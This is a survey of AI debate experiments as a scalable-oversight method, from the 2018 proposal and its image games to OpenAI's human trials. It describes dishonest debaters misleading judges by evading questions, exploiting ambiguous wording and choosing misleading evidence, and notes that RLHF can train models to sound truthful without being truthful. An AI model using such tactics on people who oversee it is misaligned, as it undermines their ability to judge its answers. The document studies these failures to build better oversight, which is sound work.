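# Structured and free-text formats in AI debate experiments since 2018

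## What a debate experiment is and what its format consists of

In an AI debate experiment, two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is better. The debaters and the judge may each be language models or people standing in for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. Researchers at OpenAI, New York University (NYU), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since tried it under many sets of rules. These rules, called the debate's format, set what the debaters may say, in what order and at what length, what evidence they may use, and what the judge decides on. Researchers have changed their minds more than once about how much of the format to fix in advance.

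### Why researchers run these experiments

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind of output that scored well. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, it trains the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debate is one proposed approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

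In a debate, a second expert is meant to do the checking that the judge cannot do. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has an incentive to expose it, because in training the judge's verdict would serve as the reward. In the announcement of the 2018 paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compared the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. The proposal assumes, in the words of Michael and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Researchers run experiments because reasoning alone cannot settle whether this holds for real judges reading real arguments.

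Most of the experiments omit the training and test only whether a judge reaches the right answer after a debate, as a stand-in for how good a training signal the verdicts would be. These experiments need questions with known answers and a judge who cannot find those answers alone. The usual design, called sandwiching, measures how close a non-expert judge gets to expert performance after a debate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker calls this the dominant approach and adds that repeatable tests of this kind are hard to build.

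Debate experiments commonly use a hidden-passage task, a reading question whose source text the debaters can read but the judge sees only through quotes. The questions nearly always come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used its science fiction stories, which average about 28,000 characters, and kept only questions that readers without a time limit got right but most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story got wrong. They cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge helps the judge little. Their limits on quoting meant that a round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

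In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected that this handicap is artificial. A future system will probably reason better than its supervisors as well as having read more. The researchers therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where a weaker model judges stronger ones and all the models see the same question.

### Judge accuracy and the consultancy baseline

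Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. With two answers, guessing gives 50%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as accuracy over debates between two copies of the same model. For a debater model D and a judge J, α(D, J) = α(D, D, J), where the first D defends the first answer and the second D defends the second. Using copies prevents a difference in skill between two models from deciding the result.

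Judge accuracy in a debate means little without a baseline. A judge who sees only the question gives a floor, and a judge who reads the whole source text gives a rough ceiling. The most important comparison in this literature is with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert and, in the assigned form, can ask questions. In that form, experimenters make the expert argue for the wrong answer half the time and tell the judge so, which gives the judge the same even odds at the start as in a debate. Khan and colleagues compute consultancy accuracy as ½[α(D, –, J) + α(–, D, J)], the average over a consultant defending each answer in turn, where the dash marks the missing opponent. They also allowed a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so that the judge would have a similar amount to read in both formats.

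Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one expert, no opponent, and a real chance that the expert is trying to mislead. Kenton and colleagues concede that this makes it easy to beat, so they also report open consultancy, where the expert argues for the answer it would itself give. In double consultancy, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes as a baseline, two experts write their arguments independently and the judge reads both. A claim that debate beats consultancy therefore has to be read in light of which version the researchers ran.

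Accuracy also partly reflects what the judge believed before the debate, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes those beliefs into account. And when most of the answers being judged are right, a judge can score well by calling every answer right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore use macro-F1 instead, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores.

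### Debates with a judge and discussions with a vote

"Debate" also refers to a family of methods without this kind of judge. Several models discuss a question in turn and settle it by majority vote, with the aim of improving the group's reasoning or reducing its factual errors. Elasky and colleagues distinguish these methods from judged debate, where the participants address a judge who has to decide. Kenton and colleagues make much the same distinction. They want to know how well a weak judge can supervise strong models, whereas the other work uses debate to improve the models' own answers. A good result for one kind of debate is little evidence about the other.

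*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* is one borderline case. It proposes an alternative to debate in which two experts cooperate to find the truth, which resembles a discussion among models. But a weaker judge still makes the decision, so it belongs with the oversight experiments.

### The choices inside a format

The words "structured" and "free-text" each name a bundle of separate choices, which an experimenter can make one at a time:

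- Claims: debaters either list their claims singly, so that an opponent can attack one without the rest, or write connected prose.
- Next point: either the rules send the debate to one disputed claim, or each debater takes up whatever seems most useful.
- Verdict: the judge rules either on one claim, usually the last in dispute, or on the whole transcript.
- Evidence: the judge either takes the debaters' word for what a source contains or gets some material that the experimenters guarantee as genuine.
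- Judge's questions: the judge either reads in silence or may comment and ask questions between rounds.
- Turn order: debaters either write simultaneously, without seeing each other's current statement, or speak in sequence, so that the second can answer the first.
- Length: the experimenters cap the words or characters per turn, and either fix the number of rounds or let the judge stop.

A structured debate splits arguments into separate claims and has rules that determine which claim comes next. Recursion means choosing one disputed claim and making it the whole subject of the next round. A free-text debate uses ordinary prose, and the judge bases the decision on the whole transcript.

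The clearest statement of the free-text position is a draft agenda by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham for work at Anthropic and NYU, quoted in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. It describes debate with "no externally-imposed structure". Debaters learn what convinces the judge, the judge learns which norms lead to accurate verdicts, and nobody asks the judge to focus on a single crux. Bowman and Lanham expected this format to be less brittle than a tree of claims, but they also expected that some questions would take a great deal of effort to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible.

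Free-text debates can still have many rules, such as requiring quotations to be checked. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, the debater put tags around each quotation, and a program compared the words with the passage. The program marked exact matches as verified for the judge. It marked all other quotations as unverified, even those with only a harmless slip, and the judge was instructed not to trust them. The check covers only wording, so a debater can still mislead the judge with a genuine quotation taken out of context.

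Experimenters also have to choose the order and length of turns. When debaters speak in sequence, the second can rebut the first's closing argument and the first cannot reply. Michael and colleagues had both sides write their openings simultaneously and then alternate. They showed the judge each round only once both speeches were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have been a clue. They let the judge decide when to stop and deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for every extra round. Without a penalty like this, the debaters could continue until they had quoted the whole story.

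Independently of these choices, experiments differ in who decides which side a debater takes. Most experimenters assign the sides. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it would give and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer, so both debaters can be right.

### The formats in order of date

OpenAI's trials with human debaters in the second half of 2019 began in free text. Two people alternated statements of up to 350 characters, and the team first planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers and count their verdicts. Dishonest debaters kept evading the point, so within months the team had moved to separate claims, recursion and cross-examination (questions to a copy of the opponent that has not seen later rounds). The groups that took up debate from 2022 returned to free text.

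OpenAI's team tried free text first, then gave it up for a structured format. Bowman and Lanham contrast their agenda with versions of the older debate proposal that had an explicit tree structure, so a reader who starts there may conclude that the early work was structured from the outset.

The return to free text began with two studies at NYU. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers produce one argument per side. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by much the same team, added a round of counter-arguments. In both studies, the judge could also look at the passage, but only for a short time, which made it hard to get through.

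| Date and experiment | Claims | Next point | Verdict on | Evidence | Judge's questions | Turn order | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018, Irving and colleagues, digit game | one pixel per move | each debater | all pixels shown | pixels always true | no | alternating | 4 or 6 pixels in all |
| May 2018, OpenAI, cat-or-dog game | free talk | each debater | the whole exchange | one true pixel per side | yes | open conversation | open |
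| 2019, OpenAI's first human trials | prose | each debater | whole transcript | quotes, in reading tasks only | no at first, later yes | alternating | 350 characters per statement |
| Late 2019, OpenAI's revised rules | separate claims and objections | dishonest debater, as the harder test | last claim in dispute | answers from cross-examination | no; debaters question each other | simultaneous | short statements, limited depth, 10 minutes for the judge |
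| April 2022, Parrish and colleagues | prose | each writer | both arguments | 1–3 snippets per side | no | independent | one turn of 500 characters; 90 seconds for the judge |
| October 2022, Parrish and colleagues | prose | each writer, in reply to one argument | arguments and counter-arguments | snippets | no | independent, then replies | two turns; 5 minutes per judgment |
| November 2023, Michael and colleagues | prose | each debater, with the judge's prompting | whole transcript | verified quotes | yes | simultaneous openings, then in sequence | 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quotes; judge stops |
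| Late 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | prose | each debater | both statements | verified quotes | no | simultaneous | one turn, no cap on quotes |
| February 2024, Khan and colleagues | prose | each debater | whole transcript | verified quotes | only in a separate interactive version | simultaneous | three rounds, 150 words per turn |
| July 2024, Kenton and colleagues | prose | each debater | whole transcript | verified quotes where there is an article | no | simultaneous; sequential as a variant | three rounds; one as a variant |
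| May 2026, Elasky and colleagues | prose | proposer and critic | one proposed answer, after the whole transcript | judge sees the full problem | no | answer, critic's stance, then simultaneous speeches | two rounds of speeches |

The digit game fits neither bundle, because each move is a single small claim, as in a structured debate, but the judge decides on everything at once. The rows also differ in their tasks, judges and debaters as well as their format, and for this reason Elasky and colleagues decline to reconcile the earlier results with one another.

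Two later experiments vary other parts of the design. In July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compared a five-turn debate with fixed, opposing positions with its cooperative alternative. In October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used several judges per debate instead of the usual one.

Theorists have continued to design debate protocols with strict rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) presents a new one. To prove that such a protocol leads to correct answers, theorists must first specify both what the debaters may do and how the judge should evaluate their arguments.

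## The 2018 proposal: a proof about short statements and two image games

In the zero-sum debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in May 2018, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, following a plain instruction such as choosing whoever "said the most useful true thing". Training requires the full exchange, but afterwards a user can simply take the answer.

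The 2018 proposal illustrates debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because this judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer and then of Alaska after Alice's objection.

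Debaters may not abandon one claim for another. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "no, Hawaii", she should lose, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters are used to the opposite rule, under which an unanswered point counts against them. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find the one-refutation rule unintuitive and keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown another of that debater's points to be misleading.

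### Why the debate narrows to one small point

The full case for an answer contains every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. This tree of arguments is too large for anyone to read, so a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on all the ways the game could continue, but one game between two strong players is good evidence about which move is best, and a novice can count the score at the end.

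The 2018 proposal also describes a debate about counting prime numbers. In a small example, Alice claims that 173 of the 1,024 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 are prime, when the true count is 172. The rules also require her to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 up, so at least one of her counts must be false if they are to add up to 173. She says 97 and 76. Bob knows the true counts and challenges the 76. Alice splits that half again and says 38 and 38, but the true counts are 38 and 37, so Bob challenges the upper part. Each challenge halves the range, so after ten challenges a single number remains, say 1,023, which Alice has to call prime. Alice loses because the judge can check that 1,023 is divisible by three.

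Each of the ten steps offers a choice of two halves, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. The judge follows only one, which takes ten additions and one primality test. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won, because her figures would have been correct in whichever half he challenged.

The method works only if Bob challenges a half that contains an error. If he challenges a half where Alice's figures are correct, she can tell the truth from then on and her false total survives. The judge never looks at the other 1,023 numbers, so the only reason to trust the result is that Bob knew where the error was and wanted to win.

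### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues generalise the example with tools from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. What H can answer then depends on the help it gets:

- Alone, H answers questions in the class P.
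- If one debater supplies evidence x for H to check, the class is NP. The answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x) holds, that is, when some x makes H accept.
- If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, so x has to survive every possible reply.
- If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

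PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

The proof takes two lines because most of it is the textbook theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. Perfect play therefore gives the right verdict.

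A judge who can check only the last small step of an argument can get correct answers to questions far beyond its own ability if both debaters play perfectly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) restates the result with the same condition. The result also assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. Later theorists studied debaters with limited computing power, and the team behind OpenAI's human trials argued that cross-examination extends the result to a larger class, NEXP.

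The halving trick works for a simulation in which each step determines the next, but random steps cause a problem even for perfect debaters. A dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the end result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

### What the proof implies for the format

The prime-counting debate is effectively a structured debate with recursion, though it isn't called one. Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments in general can be rearranged so that the debater states what the first half of the argument establishes and the opponent chooses which half to examine.

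In the theorem, the judge H receives the whole transcript, but Irving and colleagues add that the result still holds if H sees only a few statements at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a judge should rule on the last disputed claim or on the whole transcript. It also lets the theorist choose H to suit the problem, which isn't possible with a human judge. And when the question is in ordinary English, the debaters aren't given a list of subclaims that are guaranteed to add up to an answer.

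Irving and colleagues imagined a harder case, in which Alice says that a mathematical proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they reach a single inference, which may be full of words the judge doesn't know. The judge can still see whether it follows from premises that both debaters accept. Alice can't keep rejecting premises, because she has committed to where the *first* mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. They did not know whether people are good at checking inferences about things they don't understand, or whether a debater could hide a flaw from both the opponent and the judge.

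Much ordinary argument also involves weighing several pieces of weak evidence. For these cases, the 2018 proposal suggests that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. It says this should work perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but leaves open whether it works in other cases. It also suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. Michael and colleagues later pointed out a more basic difficulty, that a judge can't always determine whether a debater has lied. A false count of primes always contains a smaller false count that an opponent can point to, but a vague or slanted sentence may not contain any smaller false claim.

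### The digit-image experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in prose, so Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels.

The judge is a small neural network trained to name the digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Its input shows which pixels are revealed and how bright each one is. Irving and colleagues trained one judge on six pixels per image and another on four. On random pixels, the judges reached 59.4% and 48.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

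The honest debater claims the correct digit and the dishonest debater claims another. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each until they have revealed four or six in total. They cannot lie about a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones. The judge network then scores the two claimed digits on the revealed pixels, and the higher score wins. Irving and colleagues chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search instead of training the debaters. This method plays out many possible continuations (10,000 per move here) and prefers moves that led to good results. The search had full access to the judge, so it approximated perfect play against that network.

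They also ran a version in which the dishonest debater did not have to declare a digit in advance. Here the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the dishonest debater.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, false digit not declared | Debate, false digit declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | dishonest | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
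| 4 | mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | dishonest | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The best-known result is the rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% alone to 88.9% with debate. Irving and colleagues played nine games per image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a loss if any of the nine lies succeeded. The honest debater therefore had to beat every lie, though only one at a time. This makes the comparison less uneven than it may look, since the judge alone picks from ten digits and the judge in a debate picks from two.

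The declaration rule made a difference of 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. Once the false digit is fixed, the honest debater only has to choose pixels that rule out that digit. Without the rule, the dishonest debater can change which digit it claims as pixels are revealed. This is the only 2018 result that bears directly on format, and it favours making debaters commit early.

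When the dishonest debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The honest debater therefore could not show the best evidence against an 8, which is a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

Debaters in this game argue only by revealing pixels, and every pixel they reveal is accurate, so they make no false statements during the argument. They don't explain inferences or dispute the meaning of words. The experiment therefore doesn't test any language format, structured or free-text. It supports the narrower conclusion that this network did better on pixels chosen by two opponents than on pixels chosen at random.

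The 2018 comparison with random pixels needs care, because random pixels are a weak baseline. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compares debate with consultancy in a similar game, where the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. With a fixed judge like the one in 2018 and the strongest possible play, the first debater's answer was right more often than the consultant's, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six sets of images. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's guesses over random sets of cells. The opponent may have done little more than keep the first debater away from the odd combinations of cells that fool the judge.

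The post also reports results for judges trained on the evidence that the players chose. When these judges could see the declared answers, accuracy on MNIST was 93.3% to 94.1% with two-turn debate, depending on the scoring rule, and 94.4% with consultancy. In a further test, letting the players attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, a minimal form of argument, hardly changed accuracy. These results may not carry over to reading tasks, because random cells of an image usually point towards the right answer, whereas random lines from a book rarely help with a particular question.

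### The cat-or-dog game

OpenAI also built a website where people could play all three roles. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them argued for the wrong animal. They could talk freely to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge saw on a blank background. Irving and colleagues explained in OpenAI's announcement that anything the debaters said might be a lie. Each debater could also reveal one pixel per game, and the judge knew that this pixel was genuine.

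In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and draws a small rectangle around what she calls its green eye. Bob can't accept that, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green thing is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she marks. They go on until they disagree about one pixel and Bob has run out of plausible explanations. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

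Although each debater can reveal only one pixel, Alice can state the colour of as many pixels as she likes. If she gives a false colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can treat every colour he leaves unchallenged as agreed. This doesn't help when both debaters agree that a pixel is green but disagree about whether it belongs to an eye or to grass. The judge then has to decide whose explanation fits better, much as in any other debate in prose.

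Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found that the honest debater usually won, but they published no win rates. To make the game fairer to the dishonest debater, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot. That difficulty may explain some of the honest debater's advantage.

The game already combined free talk with verified evidence, as researchers did again in 2023 with prose and verified quotes. Unlike a quoted sentence, which can persuade a judge by itself, a single pixel means almost nothing until the debaters have narrowed their disagreement to it. The game therefore leads them to a small factual dispute without any rule about separate claims.

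### Debates limited to simple facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the digit game into a mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on them. The debaters give their answers, then take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time for N rounds. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them perfectly. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate gets the better score.

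If the answer depends on no more than N features, debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. This guarantee fails with N + 1 relevant features. The worst-case error can then be 1, the maximum, and for some questions the average error is ½.

Kovařík and Carey constructed questions on which debate fails in recognisable ways. If the question is whether all of K conditions hold, the honest debater may have to show every one, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, a single unrevealed feature can reverse the answer. A judge who expects few 1s will be confident after every turn but change sides each time a debater reveals another 1. Irving and colleagues had proposed checking for such swings by asking judges for their opinion after each statement. A dishonest debater can also stall by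 raising an unlikely problem that takes the honest debater one or more turns to explain away.

Kovařík and Carey also showed that a debate is probably far from reliable if swapping the order of the debaters changes their scores a lot. In the four-pixel digit game without declared answers, the honest debater won 17 percentage points more often when moving second. Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. Their strengths then add up, the order doesn't matter, and the judge can sometimes stop early without changing the result.

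The model leaves out the high-level claims that made the prime-counting debate so short. When Alice says that there are 76 primes between 512 and 1,023, she makes one claim about 512 numbers, and Bob can challenge it if it is false. Such claims would also help with the question about K conditions. An honest debater who can reveal only single facts needs 1,024 turns to prove that 1,024 conditions all hold. If the opponent has to say which half contains the failure, then which half of that half, and so on, ten steps lead to one condition that the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey thought that high-level claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, were probably critical to the success of debate, but left modelling them to future work.

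## OpenAI's human trials, 2019–2020: from free text to separate claims and cross-examination

Debates between people could test the broad claims that people make when they argue, which the 2018 image games had left out. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed such debates. Language models could not yet argue well in prose, so people would play both debaters and the judge, and researchers would apply the lessons to models later. The paper also warned that if researchers picked debaters at random, honest debaters might win only because nobody had practised lying.

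A few informal debates had already shown how easily the format could fail. In one, two debaters argued about whether P and BPP, two classes of computing problems, are probably equal. They could cite short extracts from mathematical definitions on Wikipedia, but not any page that answered the question. The organisers had them write a full transcript with only minimal interaction with one layperson, then showed it to other laypeople, so that hesitation wouldn't give the dishonest debater away. Even the layperson who had been present misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know what this judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. The main lesson they drew was that the structure of a debate "matters a great deal".

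### The free-text trials

*Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the human trials that a team at OpenAI ran next, in the second half of 2019. The team included Irving and Christiano, who had helped propose debate in 2018.

OpenAI's team first planned a conventional experiment in which two debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team would show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before they had read anything about the question. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the correct answer or for a wrong one, and it is close to what later researchers called consultancy.

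The workers were a poor source of data because they tried to finish as quickly as possible. The team also suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters. It therefore switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to them and who spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

In free text, the dishonest debater could often steer the debate away from the flaw in an argument by ignoring a question, pretending to misunderstand it, or complaining that it was too vague to answer. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then added a new question on another point. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. Many debates never narrowed, and both sides kept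 repeating slightly different versions of their most persuasive point.

The dishonest debater could also win by choosing how to approach the problem. A typical false argument divided the problem up wrongly, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. If this was the first compelling account the judge heard, the honest debater could only attack it, which seemed to go worse than presenting the main account. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised the related concern that attacking and defending are unequal tasks, a known problem in competitive debating. The team also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage.

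In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes argued that a better reader would not solve the problem. Suppose that two physicists discuss a question you don't understand, and each tells you that the other's argument contains a mistake. However closely you read, you can't tell which alleged mistake to look into, though the physicists can. Barnes concluded that the rules should use the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, instead of leaving the judge to guess.

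### A target instead of a statistical comparison

The team dropped its planned comparison with baselines. A small average benefit to judges would not have been enough, because a model trained to win would search for whatever lies still worked. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, so they aimed for judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted experimenters and participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Checking this was much faster than running a statistical comparison, so the team could revise the rules more often.

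From then on, the team did most of the testing internally. They ran debates, and when the dishonest side won, they tried to describe the trick precisely, with a practical example or a theoretical case. Then they designed a rule against it, made the rule practical for people to use, and started again. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to test it further with harder questions, more debates, outside testers and perhaps a bounty. If some dishonest strategy reliably won on a question, that would suggest that human evaluators could not supervise a more expert system on questions of that kind.

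People who know the rules and are trying to break them find faults quickly, but they will find more than ordinary debaters would, so their results are weak evidence of how common the faults are. The team also judged for itself whether each new rule had helped, and in at least one debate Barnes played both debaters.

### Why the team chose physics puzzles

The team tried hidden-passage tasks, which researchers at NYU and Anthropic later used, but settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

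Barnes and colleagues chose these problems partly because they involve concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. A judge who hasn't read a story can usually understand the facts once a debater quotes them, but a judge who doesn't understand displacement can read every word of an argument about it and still not know who is right. They thought debate would eventually have to deal with this difficulty.

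The team also chose puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could answer reliably. It wanted debaters to combine several strands of reasoning, so it excluded puzzles with a single decisive argument for the right answer. It avoided questions with a lot of formal mathematics because it was already fairly confident that debate would work on them.

Debaters also needed to understand why an answer was correct, not just know it from observation. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, failed this requirement because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a good explanation of why. When the team tried to write the dishonest argument for several other questions, it realised that the wording left a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer.

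### The rules for separate claims

The team looked at formal styles of argument, at ways of making debaters commit in advance, and at several forms of recursion. Because it worried about asymmetry, it wanted both debaters to move simultaneously, to present a positive case and to attack the other's case. By the end of 2019, a round worked like this:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it. Each writes an argument of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the claim or objection at the top, can be at most 250 characters long.
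2. Both debaters then write objections to each other's argument, again with 250 characters in total. An objection can attack a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument. To challenge an objection is to accept that the whole debate may depend on it.
4. One challenged objection, along with what it objects to, becomes the subject of the next round.
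5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

The rules did not specify who should choose the objection in step 4. The team let the dishonest debater choose for the time being, because rules that still worked under this condition would be more robust.

Judges could read the earlier rounds for context but had to decide the last round. They had to assume that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and to make only true claims. They could therefore accept anything both debaters agreed on and look for evidence of a lie, which is easier than weighing two whole cases against each other. The assumption can be false in training, where both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't undermine the theory, because honesty remains the best strategy if it beats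 every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less sure about its effect on training. If judges reward complete honesty but don't reliably prefer a small lie to a big one, a model that starts out dishonest gets little guidance on how to improve.

The team was less comfortable with its instructions to judges about concessions. If a debate ended early because a debater had conceded every objection, it told them to assume that each objection was probably valid. But conceding an objection that is probably invalid can be good tactics. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning the debate should concede an objection that they have only an 85% chance of defeating. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

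As in the 2018 prime-counting debate, the judge has to trust that a capable opponent would have challenged any false claim. Barnes told Filan that a single transcript therefore doesn't have to be convincing on its own.

### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the rules with a smaller, trickier version of the 2018 prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

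To support the answer of nine, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, which leaves four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first and says that there are four primes up to 10. The next round is about this disagreement.

The dishonest debater now has to argue for a total of five, and claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10" to add to the three primes up to 5. Whether this claim is true depends on whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the argument counts 5 twice, since it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If it doesn't, no prime is counted twice, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime in the range.

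Each reading has a flaw in a different place. If the honest debater attacks the count, the dishonest debater can say that the range includes 5, and if the honest debater attacks the addition, the dishonest debater can say that the range excludes 5.

Before objecting, the honest debater asks the dishonest debater, outside the main debate, to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The honest debater can now safely object that there is only one such prime, and this becomes the subject of the last round. The judge sees the claim with the question and answer beside it and needs to check only the numbers from 6 to 10. The honest debater wins this round and therefore the debate about the primes up to 20. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have objected instead that the two counts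 don't add up to five.

### How separate claims made ambiguity worse

Vague wording, already a problem in free text, became more serious once the debate moved from one claim to another, because a claim separated from its argument loses the context that helped fix its meaning. A debater can't define a difficult concept precisely in 250 characters, and when asked about the claim later, can choose whichever meaning is most convenient.

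In the general pattern Barnes and colleagues describe, a dishonest debater argues for a conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. X is ambiguous, and on one reading it is true but doesn't imply Y, while on another it implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first reading to defend X and the second to defend the step from X to Y. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

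The problem arose in a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that the water would spill over when the air escaped, because the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water. The water level would actually hardly change, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the escaping air weighs almost nothing.

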